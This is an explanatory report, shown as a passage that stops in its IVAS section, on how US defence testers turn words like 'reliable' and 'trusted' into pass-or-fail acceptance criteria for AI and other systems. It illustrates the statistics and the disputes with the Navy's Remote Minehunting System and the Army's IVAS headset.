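# How vague trustworthiness requirements become acceptance criteria in military AI acquisition

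## From a word in a requirement to a pass or fail decision

Military acquisition is the process by which a defence ministry decides what equipment it needs, pays companies to develop it, tests the result and hands it to its forces. Officials use requirements to state what a system must do. A requirement for a truck may be a plain quantity, such as its range in kilometres. For artificial intelligence (AI), defence policies call for systems that are "trusted", "reliable" or "under appropriate human judgment", but a buyer cannot use these terms alone to decide whether to accept a delivery. The buyer needs an acceptance criterion, which consists of a measure, a threshold (the minimum acceptable value), test conditions and a rule for turning the results into a decision.

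In the United States, the Department of Defense (DoD), which calls itself the Department of War in recent documents, is responsible for this work, which its staff call test and evaluation. Testing collects data on a system, and evaluation compares the system's performance with what the buyer expected, to inform a decision about what to do next. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) credited the Department of the Air Force (DAF) with some 70 years of successful test and evaluation of conventional weapons, but found that it had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

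### Seven choices behind one word

If an invented requirement says "the drone shall reliably identify vehicles," somebody has to settle which attribute it refers to. "Reliably" might mean that the drone seldom breaks down, or that its answers are seldom wrong. "Identify" might mean noticing a vehicle, telling a truck from a tank, or telling an enemy tank from a friendly one. Suppose the army that wants the drone settles on naming the correct type of vehicle. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs such testing, a working group of testers, users, engineers and intelligence staff would join in this decision while the requirements are still in draft, to confirm that they are measurable, testable and relevant to the mission. For AI, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer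 also issues guidance on what makes a requirement testable, according to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024).

The next step is to choose a measure, the quantity that stands for the attribute. The share of tanks that the drone labels as tanks is inadequate on its own, because a drone that labels every object a tank would score perfectly. The share of all vehicles that it names correctly is better. A measure of the mission may be better still, such as how many enemy vehicles a company finds with the drone and without it. Testers and developers have argued over this choice for decades. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review of 13 weapon programmes by the audit arm of Congress, describes several such disputes between the armed services and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent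 testing official. For a new assault ship, meant to move troops and equipment ashore, the Navy proposed to measure compliance with technical specifications. DOT&E insisted on measuring the movement ashore.

The threshold can come from the mission, from the performance of the equipment already in service, or from what the contractor thinks it can achieve. These sources seldom give the same number. For the Longbow Apache helicopter, DOT&E held the Army to a 20 percent improvement over the older model, although that figure had never been formally included in the test plan. In the drone example, the army picks 0.90, or nine vehicles in ten.

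A target of nine in ten also needs stated operating conditions, which are the range of environments, tasks and adversaries for which the claim is meant to hold. A drone may score 0.99 over a desert at noon but 0.60 over snow at dusk, with netting over the vehicles. DoD's instruction calls for testing across the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes, and against realistic threats. If a system works in only part of that range, the verdict may include those limits. For example, DOT&E eventually judged one air-dropped anti-armour weapon effective and suitable when aircraft released it at low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive.

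Someone then has to write the scoring rule, which often decides the outcome. They must decide whether a correct answer counts if it came after thirty seconds, or after the operator corrected the drone. They must also decide whether a hill hiding the vehicle makes the trial a failure or no trial at all. Air Force testers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that watches ground movement. When terrain blocked the radar, they proposed to record "nothing significant to report", and DOT&E objected that nothing could be seen. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, the dispute was over which data to count. The Army had reported that the launch unit met its reliability criterion, but DOT&E excluded data from before the initial operational test as unrealistic and found that the unit missed the criterion on the remaining data.

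Sample size, the number of trials, affects the cost of testing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, DOT&E determines how many units the Pentagon buys for operational testing of a major programme, and the service's own test agency does so for smaller ones. The same section makes the programme under test pay for the required tests, so a manager who agrees to more flights pays for them out of the drone's own budget. It also bars a contractor that helped to develop the system from taking any part in setting the criteria for data collection and evaluation.

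The last step is to set the decision rule, which states which results lead to which action. DoD's 2024 manual on test plans requires a chart that links each upcoming decision to the measures and evaluation criteria a system must meet first. For the drone, the finished criterion might read: "The drone shall name the correct vehicle type within ten seconds on every one of 22 daytime flights over open country, against five types of vehicle, some of them under netting. The army rejects the drone after a single failure." People chose all of these numbers, since the word "reliably" doesn't specify any of them, and other people could have written a test that the same drone would pass easily or almost never.

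### The arithmetic of pass or fail trials

The figure of 22 flights comes from a short calculation. Call the drone's true reliability *R*, the probability that it names a vehicle correctly in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. The buyer worries about a drone that is no better than the threshold and gets through by luck. To hold the chance of that to 10 percent, the buyer needs enough trials that 0.90ⁿ is at most 0.10. Taking logarithms gives the general formula for a test that allows no failures:

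n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required reliability), rounded up.

At 90 percent confidence and a required reliability of 0.90, this comes to 21.85, which rounds up to 22 trials. "90 percent confidence" means that a drone whose reliability is 0.90 or lower would fail this test at least nine times in ten. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 90 percent chance of being reliable enough.

The number of trials needed rises steeply with the required reliability. Showing a reliability of 0.99 takes 230 trials without a failure, and 0.999 takes 2,302, which at ten flights a day is more than seven months of flying without a failure. Even 0.999 may be too low for a weapon that must almost never mistake an ambulance for a tank. Some requirements count hours between failures instead of successes per trial, which takes a different formula but presents the same difficulty.

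A drone that meets the requirement can also fail the test by chance. If its true reliability is 0.95, comfortably above the requirement, its chance of 22 straight successes is 0.95²², or about 32 percent, so it fails about 68 percent of the time. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the buyer's (or consumer's) risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the developer's (or producer's) risk. A test with no failures allowed is the cheapest way to limit the buyer's risk, but it increases the developer's. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a drone would need a true reliability of about 0.995.

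Running more trials and allowing some failures eases the conflict. The table gives the chance of passing under three plans, which all limit the buyer's risk at the 0.90 threshold to 10 percent.

| True reliability | No failures in 22 trials | At most 1 in 38 | At most 13 in 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 43% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 94% | over 99% |

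The test needs about 190 flights, nearly nine times the original number, to make a drone at 0.95 likely to pass and a drone at 0.90 likely to fail. A programme that cannot run that many has to decide who bears the risk. It can keep the strict rule and reject many good drones, or loosen the rule and accept more bad ones. Arguments about how much testing is enough are often about who should bear this risk.

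### What learned software does to the sum

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that the test conditions represent those of use. All three assumptions are questionable for ordinary hardware, and more so for learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

Trials are independent if, once the true reliability is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the next. A worn bearing may fail on one flight and hold on another, but an image classifier that mistakes a certain truck under a certain net will tend to make the same mistake on every similar pass. Suppose the drone makes ten passes over each of 23 vehicles, and for each vehicle it is either right on all ten or wrong on all ten. The 230 logged trials appear to support a reliability claim of 0.99, but they contain only as much information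 as 23 independent trials, which support a claim of about 0.90.

Adding a second classifier as a check has the same problem. If two components each fail once in a hundred trials, and fail independently, both fail in the same trial once in ten thousand. The chipmaker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that this multiplication does not hold for neural networks, because one cause can make both networks fail at once and no known technique can analyse such common-cause failures. NVIDIA's alternative for self-driving cars pairs a neural network with conventional rule-based software and uses a third module to arbitrate between them. Claiming the lower failure rate then requires showing that the network and the rule-based software fail for different reasons.

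Developers changed weapons after testing them long before AI. The Army made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin after its initial operational test in 1993, and argued that success in technical tests was assurance enough. DOT&E insisted on another operational test before full production. With AI, developers plan to retrain the model as conditions change, and strictly speaking the 22 successes are evidence only about the version tested. The National Academies committee pointed out that the units that receive an AI system have no staff or equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify it. DoD's 2024 instruction partly addresses this by directing programme managers to set measurable triggers for repeat evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change in the operating environment. It also calls for more dynamic follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems. It is harder to decide how large a change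 to a model should cancel an earlier result, and the arithmetic does not provide a threshold.

The assumption that test conditions are representative may be the weakest of the three. The committee was certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave unexpectedly. The drone described earlier scores 0.99 over desert and 0.60 over snow. If all 22 test flights take place over desert, it passes four times in five. If three in ten of its real missions are over snow, its reliability in service is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 0.87, which is below the requirement. More desert flights would only make the buyer more confident in a figure that is too high. An enemy who learns what confuses the drone will deliberately make those conditions more common.

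### Who tests, and why Congress stepped in

Developmental and operational testing supply the evidence. While engineers are still designing the system, developmental testing checks whether it meets its technical specification. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that both contractors and the government conduct it. For the drone, it would include running the classifier on stored images and flying the aircraft over a test range with engineers at the controls. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out the mission with the system under realistic conditions. A tired platoon would fly the drone in bad weather against soldiers trying to hide their vehicles. The government conducts these tests, and the law bars the contractor's employees from taking part except in roles they would also fill in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not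 satisfy the statutory requirement.

The Javelin shows why a system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. DOT&E required soldiers to carry the missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because an external pin and its wiring were poorly designed, and the Army redesigned the part.

US operational testers report whether a system is effective and whether it is suitable. A system is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions, and suitable if the unit can keep it running in the field. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, safety and training. Both definitions concern people using equipment, so a drone with an excellent classifier can still be unsuitable if its batteries fail in the cold.

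Until 1983 the organisations that ran acquisition programmes also oversaw these tests. In June of that year GAO told Congress that the Pentagon was short of aerial targets and simulators for enemy electronic warfare, and was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), the data sheets sent to Congress also left out test results and known weaknesses. GAO backed a bill to create an independent testing director, which a bipartisan coalition passed that year over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls "vehement objections" from Pentagon leaders and the defence industry. The president appoints the director with Senate confirmation, according to DOT&E, and the director sends reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense.

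In 1988 GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* judged that operational testing under DOT&E was still methodologically inadequate and tended to make weapons look better than they were. By 1997 GAO was more positive, finding that DOT&E's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely in the 13 cases it studied. The services mostly supported the office's independence but complained that its extra tests were unnecessary or unaffordable. GAO attributed these disputes to different views of acceptable risk. DOT&E urged more trials before full production, while the services were willing to go ahead with fewer. The office's independence has always been open to political pressure. Most recently, in May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut staff and functions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

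### Acceptance, verdict and fielding

"The drone passed" can refer to any of three decisions, which different people make at different times on different evidence.

One pass or fail decision is whether to accept a delivery. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, the government takes ownership of goods by accepting them, as defined in FAR's *Subpart 46.1*. The contracting officer normally makes this decision but can delegate it, according to SamSearch's summary of *FAR 46.502*. Acceptance acknowledges that the goods conform to the contract's quality and quantity requirements, according to FAR's *46.501 General*, so it covers fitness for combat only if the contract does. If the contract specifies 95 percent accuracy on a fixed set of images, a drone that achieves this conforms, even if it performs poorly over snow. Agencies must ordinarily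 reject goods that do not conform, but the rules also allow them to accept goods conditionally and set a date by which the contractor must correct the defects.

Operational testing produces a separate verdict. For a major programme, DOT&E reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". This is an expert opinion and does not oblige anyone to buy or refuse the items.

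Senior officials then decide whether to produce the system in quantity and whether to field it, meaning to give it to operational units. For major weapons, the law forbids the Pentagon to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the initial operational test is complete and Congress has DOT&E's report, which does not have to be favourable. The law does not forbid using a system in operations before the full-production decision, but if the Pentagon decides to do so, DOT&E must report as soon as practicable afterwards.

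Under another section of the U.S. Code, one purpose of low-rate production is to supply representative articles for operational tests, so the government takes delivery of many units before anyone can know the test results. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), these early batches are in many cases 10 percent of the total purchase.

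GAO's 1997 review describes three systems that went into full production despite serious problems. DOT&E found the M1A2 tank unsuitable because its turret moved without command, its hot surfaces burned the crew and its machine gun fired by accident. The Pentagon approved full-rate production anyway, and testers did not find the safety faults resolved until follow-on testing that resumed in 1996. Joint STARS had already deployed to Bosnia when DOT&E found it unsuitable as tested, with 18 of 71 performance criteria demonstrated. Turbulence behind the C-17 transport aircraft could collapse the parachutes of troops jumping from aircraft in close formation. Spacing the aircraft safely stretched a large airdrop to two and a half hours, when the Army was considering a requirement of about 30 minutes. None of these production decisions broke the law, and some may have been sensible, since an imperfect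 tank can be better than the one it replaces, but they were not evidence that the systems had passed.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The tests described so far evaluate equipment and the units using it. A policy that requires "trusted" AI may instead be referring to trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify that reliance. Even specialists blur the two. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a person's perception of it.

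The National Academies committee adopted a definition from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its intended job well and does nothing undesirable, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. The committee preferred the term "justified confidence" to a yes-or-no notion of trust. It meant confidence that is based on evidence from design and testing, and that users build up over time for particular tasks.

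DoD's manual on test plans lists "user trust in the system" among the things to evaluate under suitability, next to workload and usability, and lists reliability separately. This is reasonable as long as nobody confuses user trust with reliability. Suppose twenty soldiers fly the drone for a week over parked trucks in good light and rate their trust in it at six out of seven on a questionnaire. The score measures the soldiers' trust, and the drone still performs as badly over snow as it did before. Conversely, soldiers who once saw the drone misidentify an ambulance as a tank may ignore its classifier from then on, even if the classifier is trustworthy and right 99 times in 100.

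Trust still matters to trustworthiness because of the last part of Tate's definition. Operators who trust the drone too much will act on its errors, and those who trust it too little will reject its correct answers. In both cases, they are not using it correctly. A test can detect this only if it records, for each trial, whether the drone was right and whether the operator relied on it. The buyer can then count how often operators accepted a wrong answer and how often they overrode a right one, which an average trust score doesn't show.

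## Reliable: the Navy's Remote Minehunting System

Unlike the invented drone, the US Navy's Remote Minehunting System had a numerical definition of "reliable" from early on, but the Navy and DOT&E disagreed for years about whether the system came close to meeting it. After a test in late 2013, the Navy put the reliability of the system's unmanned vehicle at 192.5 hours between serious failures, while DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from the same test.

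The Navy started the programme in 1993 so that ships and sailors could search for mines from outside the minefield. The system's main part was a diesel-powered, semi-autonomous vehicle that towed a sonar and travelled almost entirely under water, with only a mast showing. Lockheed Martin built the vehicle and Raytheon the sonar. The Navy eventually chose the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small, fast warship that carries different equipment for different missions, to carry the system, and planned to put two vehicles on each ship equipped for mine work. The vehicle could search by itself or under a sailor's radio control. It stored its sonar data on a hard drive, and operators looked through the data for mines after recovering the vehicle.

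The measure was mean time between operational mission failures, which is the hours of operation divided by the number of failures serious enough to spoil a mission. A vehicle that runs for 300 hours and has four such failures scores 75 hours. Someone still has to define "hour of operation" and "mission failure".

### From 150 hours to 75

The original threshold was 150 hours. *Remote Minehunting System* (Bailey, Gallo and colleagues, 2010), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, listed seven test results from 2005 to 2008. They ranged from 12 to 92 hours, and the last was the lowest. According to the study's calculations, the first result, 22 hours, was already reason enough for the Navy to reject the design or at least keep testing it. The Navy instead ordered eight units between 2005 and 2008 for $103.7 million.

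In December 2009 the Navy told Congress that the programme had breached the legal limits on growth in a weapon's unit cost, known as the Nunn-McCurdy limits. The cost per unit, including development, had risen 85 percent, from $12.1 million to $22.4 million. Fein reported in the trade publication Defense Daily that, in a Navy official's view, the breach did not mean the system had technical problems. Bailey and colleagues' findings partly support this view. They attributed about half of the increase to the Navy's decision to buy 52 vehicles instead of 106, at a slower rate, and about a quarter to reliability problems. They found no sign that reliability had influenced the decision to buy fewer. But PARCA (2010), the Pentagon office that investigates such breaches, found that managers had failed to deal with reliability problems apparent since 2005, and that the system had yet to reach "even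 the reduced requirements the Navy has now stipulated".

The reduced requirement was 75 hours. The Navy argued that the 150-hour figure was out of date because it did not account for the system's role on the LCS. When the Pentagon certified a restructured programme in June 2010, it made 75 hours the goal of a new effort to improve the vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for 2010, a status report on the programme, tied the figure to a second requirement. According to the programme's models, if the vehicle achieved 75 hours, the whole system could be available 80 percent of the time.

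It is sensible to derive a threshold from what the system has to do, and a lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. But the 150-hour threshold had applied to the whole system, while the new goal applied only to the vehicle, so a mission lost to a broken sonar no longer had to count. In tests in 2014 and 2015, six of the system's 31 mission failures originated outside the vehicle.

Even 75 hours was ambitious given the system's record. Engineers often describe reliability growth by a slope, which relates the average time between failures to the accumulated hours of testing. Bailey and colleagues put the minehunting system's slope at 0.23, below the range of 0.3 to 0.6 where almost all improvement programmes should fall. At 0.23, ten times as much testing multiplies the time between failures by about 1.7, compared with two to four for slopes in that range.

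### Two counts of the same test

The improvement programme was to have three phases, each ending with tests in the water. The first phase finished in November 2011. The Navy counted eight mission failures in 509 hours, or 63.6 hours per failure, according to the *Selected Acquisition Report* for that year. By June 2013 it was reporting 213.7 hours per failure, based on 855 hours of operation. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014) records that the programme office decided the third phase was unnecessary and spent the savings on fitting the system to the ship. In further tests that ended in December 2013, with sailors operating the equipment, the Navy counted two failures in 385 hours, which is the source of the 192.5-hour figure.

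DOT&E's estimates were lower throughout. The table gives both sides' figures for three versions of the vehicle, in hours between mission failures.

| Version of the vehicle | Navy | DOT&E |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, before the improvement programme | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, tested in late 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, on partial results in August 2015 | 39 | 25.0 |

Most of the gap came from scoring. In its fiscal 2013 report, DOT&E objected to the improvement programme's reliability measure, which counted post-mission analysis as operating time even though the vehicle was out of the water and switched off while operators studied its data. The measure allowed extra maintenance during a test if the work took no more than two hours. It also left out several critical failures that operational testers would have scored as mission failures. The vehicle did not have to carry a realistic load, and the contractor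 ran the tests from shore in calm conditions, so the tests did not include hoisting it on and off a moving ship. DOT&E concluded that the result was too high by at least a factor of two.

Half of 213.7 is about 107, still above the threshold, and at that point DOT&E itself thought the contractor's tests suggested some improvement. It changed its mind after the tests in late 2013. In its fiscal 2014 report, DOT&E wrote that the Navy had overstated the operating time and undercounted the failures, and that the data were too weak to conclude that the vehicle had improved since 2010. DOT&E's figure of 31.3 hours was generous in one respect, because it included only failures that the ship's crew could not fully correct.

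An invented example shows how much the result depends on which failures and hours are counted. A vehicle logs 500 hours and 20 failures, an average of 25 hours between failures. A scoring board then classes 14 of the failures as minor because the crew restarted the software each time and carried on. Counting only the other six raises the average to 83 hours. If 200 of the 500 hours were desk work done after the vehicle had come out of the water, excluding them would lower that average to 50 hours.

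| Failures counted | All 500 hours | Only the 300 hours in the water |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 25 | 15 |
| The 6 serious ones | 83 | 50 |

The vehicle and its log are the same in all four cases, but the vehicle meets the 75-hour threshold in only one.

Rescoring is sometimes legitimate. A fault that a sailor clears in ten minutes does not end a minehunting mission, and a measure that counts it the same as a dead engine will fail usable equipment. Allowing for two-hour repairs is also fair if the crew can make them at sea with the tools and spares on board, but the LCS crew mostly could not. GAO had warned that the ship would have only a limited ability to make repairs on board, and DOT&E reported in fiscal 2015 that the crew could handle little beyond simple preventive maintenance and minor repairs. Over six months of preparation and testing that year, shore-based maintenance staff worked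 more than 4,000 hours on the vehicles to support about 108 hours of minehunting.

The Navy could also point out that the measure DOT&E disliked was the one defined for the improvement programme after the 2010 review. Using that measure, the Navy declared that the vehicle had met the review's reliability criterion, so both sides could cite the same 75-hour threshold but mean different things by it.

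DOT&E also revised its own reliability figure for version 6.0 of the vehicle. It first reported an average of 34.6 hours between failures, from tests in autumn 2014. A year later it gave 46.3 hours for the same period, based on three failures in 139 hours. Counting a fourth failure would lower that to about 35 hours, so reclassifying a single event could account for the change.

### How long a test without failures must run

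The formula for pass or fail trials has a counterpart for requirements in hours. It assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, which makes the times between them follow an exponential distribution. Bailey and colleagues used the same assumption in their analysis of the early tests. If the true mean time between failures is *m*, the probability of running for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−T/m). Setting *m* to the threshold and this probability to 1 − confidence, as in the drone example, and solving for *T* gives:

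T = threshold × ln(1 / (1 − confidence)).

Demonstrating a threshold of 75 hours takes about 121 hours of testing without a failure at 80 percent confidence, and about 173 hours at 90 percent. The original threshold of 150 hours would double both figures. As with the drone, good equipment often fails a strict test. A vehicle that truly averages 150 hours between failures, twice what the Navy needed, has only a 32 percent chance of running 173 hours without one. A vehicle that averages 22.7 hours, DOT&E's eventual estimate for version 6.0, would pass about once in 2,000 attempts.

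Tests that allow some failures need more hours, and the Navy had them. Under the same assumption, two failures in 385 hours would demonstrate 75 hours with about 89 percent confidence. The Navy's claim therefore had reasonable statistical support if its scoring was right. The calculation uses only the recorded hours and failures, so more hours scored in the same way would have raised the confidence without revealing whether any failures had been left out.

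### The vehicle goes to sea

Version 6.0 was the first that the Navy tested as part of the full minehunting package aboard an LCS. The three failures in 139 hours in autumn 2014 did not show whether the vehicle met the 75-hour threshold, because DOT&E's 80 percent confidence interval ran from 20.8 to 126.1 hours. By the end of August 2015 there had been 25 vehicle failures in 568 hours, and the interval had narrowed to between 17.4 and 30.1 hours, well below the threshold.

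On 3 August 2015, during the trials, DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, wrote to the Pentagon's acquisition chief that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago". He urged officials not to report the Navy's estimates to Congress or use them for any other purpose, according to *Official* (2015) in Defense News, which obtained the memorandum. A Navy spokesman replied that the service was adding spares, training and technicians, and that the next production batch would have several upgrades the trial vehicles lacked, such as better hydraulics and fuel systems.

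By this time the two sides had largely stopped arguing about the reliability figure. The Navy's estimate for version 6.0 was 39 hours, lower than the 44.4 it had claimed before the improvement programme. The Navy now accepted that the vehicles failed too often but maintained that the system could still carry out its missions. This is a good argument in principle, because a reliability threshold is only a proxy for the ability to do a job, and a ship with a spare vehicle can tolerate some breakdowns.

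In the sea trials, the ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week using four vehicles, less than a tenth of the pace the Navy had assumed in its planning. It launched a vehicle 24 times and recovered one 18 times. On the other six occasions, a support craft had to tow the vehicle to port, and such a craft might not be available in a real minefield. The ship lasted an average of 3.5 days at sea before it lost all use of the system, needed outside repair help or had to return to port. DOT&E calculated that at this pace the Navy would need every vehicle it planned to buy, enough for 24 ships' packages, to search the area it had expected one ship to cover.

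Even a vehicle that achieved 75 hours might not have been enough. In fiscal 2014 DOT&E had warned that the system could meet all its main requirements and still fail to support the ship's mission. For example, the required search rate set no limit on false alarms and left out the time spent on planning, travelling to the search area, reviewing sonar data and recovering from breakdowns. A test against that requirement would have ignored all of these, though they slow down a real search.

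In late August 2015 Senators John McCain and Jack Reed, who led the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that they were concerned about the system's readiness for operational testing. The Navy commissioned an independent review, postponed the operational test and, in early 2016, cancelled the programme. USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs* (2016) reported Lockheed Martin's response that the vehicle (RMMV) was still the most advanced system to meet the Navy's minehunting needs. After the review, the Navy largely agreed with its critics. It decided, DOT&E reported in fiscal 2016, that relying on measures from shore-based tests had given it "a false sense of RMMV maturity" and that it had sent the system to sea too early.

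In 2011 Congress complained that operational testers kept finding faults in US programmes that developmental testing should have caught. DOT&E responded with *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a yearly survey of such cases. Testers had already found the minehunting system's poor reliability in 2005, so late discovery was not its problem. The Navy began a full operational test in 2007, abandoned it, and never started another.

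### The equipment that replaced it

The Navy's replacement plan centred on an unmanned boat towing an improved version of the same sonar, alongside mine-detecting and mine-destroying equipment carried by helicopter. The Navy originally wanted this package to clear mines at a certain rate, but that requirement also changed, to one the package could meet without clearing any. By 2021, programme officials were telling GAO that they had reduced the requirement to whether each piece of equipment could work with the ship and communicate with it, as Fabey (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes.

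The Navy declared the package ready for initial use in March 2023, although its operational testing was incomplete, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2024 that the Navy had since authorised full-rate production of the unmanned boat and its minehunting equipment. In 2025 the Navy retired its four Avenger-class minesweepers in Bahrain and replaced them with three LCSs carrying the package. The Avengers had wooden hulls and could work in or near a minefield. Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026) explains that the new ships are aluminium and have to stay outside the minefield, so they depend on the remote equipment.

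When DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, it still could not determine whether the ship and its package are effective. The Navy had not supplied enough data from operational use of two of the helicopter systems, a laser that detects mines and a device that neutralises them, according to Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026). Several retired captains who had served on minesweepers told the paper that the new ships were less effective than the old ones. A few weeks later the head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, called the equipment "a very good package".

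## Acceptable to soldiers: the Army's IVAS headset

The Navy had a threshold for its minehunting vehicle but argued about how to score the vehicle against it. The US Army's IVAS programme, which began in 2018, used soldiers' acceptance of the headset as a core measure. The Army surveyed soldiers at one test after another but never set a minimum level of acceptance. It ended up with almost 10,000 headsets in storage.

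The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a helmet-mounted display that lays digital information, such as maps and the view from a rifle's sight, over what the soldier sees. It has low-light and thermal cameras for use at night, and the soldier carries a small computer, a radio and three batteries. Microsoft adapted it from HoloLens 2, its commercial mixed-reality headset. According to DOT&E's *FY19 Army Programs*, the Army planned to combine the sensors with AI and machine learning, and bought the system through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes. Microsoft was to deliver 2,550 systems in two years, in four successively better versions.

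The Army called its method "soldier-centered design". Engineers would change the headset after each round of soldiers' comments, instead of writing a full list of requirements and testing a finished product against it. Brigadier General Anthony Potts, who ran the modernisation of infantry gear, told Breaking Defense (2019) that the Army could meet every requirement and still waste its money, because "if the soldiers don't love it, they won't wear it".

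### What the soldiers were asked

The main test events were called Soldier Touch Points. Soldiers wearing the headset navigated across country, fired at targets and cleared buildings of virtual enemies. Observers recorded whether the soldiers completed each task. The soldiers then answered surveys and took part in focus groups. The surveys used several scales, running from dissatisfied to satisfied, disagree to agree, unlikely to likely, and "would not recommend" to "would recommend".

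The table shows how opinions changed. The 2021 results come from a summary in the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), the 2023 results come from Nextgov's *Army headset's latest version clears hurdle, but service wishlist remains long* (2023), and the rest come from DOT&E.

| Event | Version | Soldiers' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | HoloLens 2 with a thermal sensor | Favourable on usability and usefulness |
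| October–November 2019 | Second prototype | Generally favourable among the 82nd Airborne and marines, much less so among Rangers and Special Forces |
| April 2021 | Fourth prototype | Both positive and negative |
| May–June 2022 | IVAS 1.0 | Low acceptance; soldiers preferred their current equipment |
| August 2023 | IVAS 1.2 prototype | Much improved over an earlier, heavier version |

These results depended on the tests, the units, the tasks and the equipment used for comparison, so they should not be read as a record of the headset getting worse and then better. The tests became harder. In March 2019 small teams tried a prototype, partly against virtual targets, while in 2022 a whole company wore the headset on three-day missions. The units also changed. DOT&E's *FY20 Army Programs* explains that in late 2019 the Rangers and Special Forces liked a few functions, such as text translation,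 but did not consider most of the rest an improvement on the thermal, low-light and GPS equipment they already had. The headset was most useful for keeping formation and spotting hidden enemies in daylight and twilight, and least useful indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy. In 2023 the soldiers praised the new headset in comparison with the old one, so their praise doesn't show whether they would have swapped their night-vision goggles for it.

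### The Inspector General's audit

In December 2020 the Pentagon's acquisition office allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it verified fixes for known problems before fielding the headsets. In March 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, according to NTSA, a trade association for training and simulation. The Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets in all.

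The Inspector General's auditors examined the programme between October 2021 and February 2022. They selected 56 survey questions from the April 2021 event, on subjects such as mobility and lethality, and sorted the answers into positive, neutral and negative. The public version of the audit withholds the questions' wording and the results. The auditors' main finding was that the Army had no percentage or other figure for judging whether acceptance was high enough. Officials at Army Futures Command took acceptance to mean "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS". The deputy programme manager said that the product description contained the acceptance requirements, but the auditors found no measurement of acceptance in it.

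The DoD OIG warned that buying the headset without user acceptance could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use, or might not use as intended. It recommended that the Army set minimum user acceptance levels for IVAS before the next test event, require other programmes to define their own, and check before production that IVAS had met its levels.

FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B* reported that the Army called the warning about waste "inflammatory". The Army pointed out that the $22 billion was the contract's ceiling and included possible sales to other services and foreign buyers. This is a fair objection, and the programme eventually cost about $1.8 billion. The Army's more important argument was that acceptance is hard to measure objectively. Soldiers give lower scores when they are tired, wet or used to the old equipment.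 They had at first been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses, so a strict minimum score might have kept out all three. The Army also said it used soldier-centered design to make trade-offs between features, and that the auditors were wrong to make acceptance the deciding factor for production.

The auditors agreed that soldiers may resist useful equipment, but replied that officials could at least use a stated goal to judge whether soldiers accepted the headset and could function in it. They wanted each programme to choose its own figure rather than have one for the whole Army. The Army agreed to verify before production that the headset met "established" acceptance measures, although no minimum had been set. It would only "explain" those measures, not define new ones.

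Congress also had doubts and withheld $350 million in procurement money until the Army completed an operational test and briefed the appropriations committees. Release of the money did not depend on the test's result.

### With and without the headset

In 2019 DOT&E had recommended a different kind of evidence: a test of platoons with the headset, and a platoon without it, against a strong opposing force. This comparison would directly measure the Army's stated goal of making soldiers more lethal, and the performance of the platoon with existing equipment would set the threshold. The Army held some comparative events in April 2021, but DOT&E withheld the results from its public report for that year. In October 2021 the Army postponed the operational test to May 2022 and fielding to September 2022. It said in Saunders and Murray (2021), *Joint ASA ALT and AFC statement on the Integrated Visual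 Augmentation System*, that it needed time to enhance the technology.

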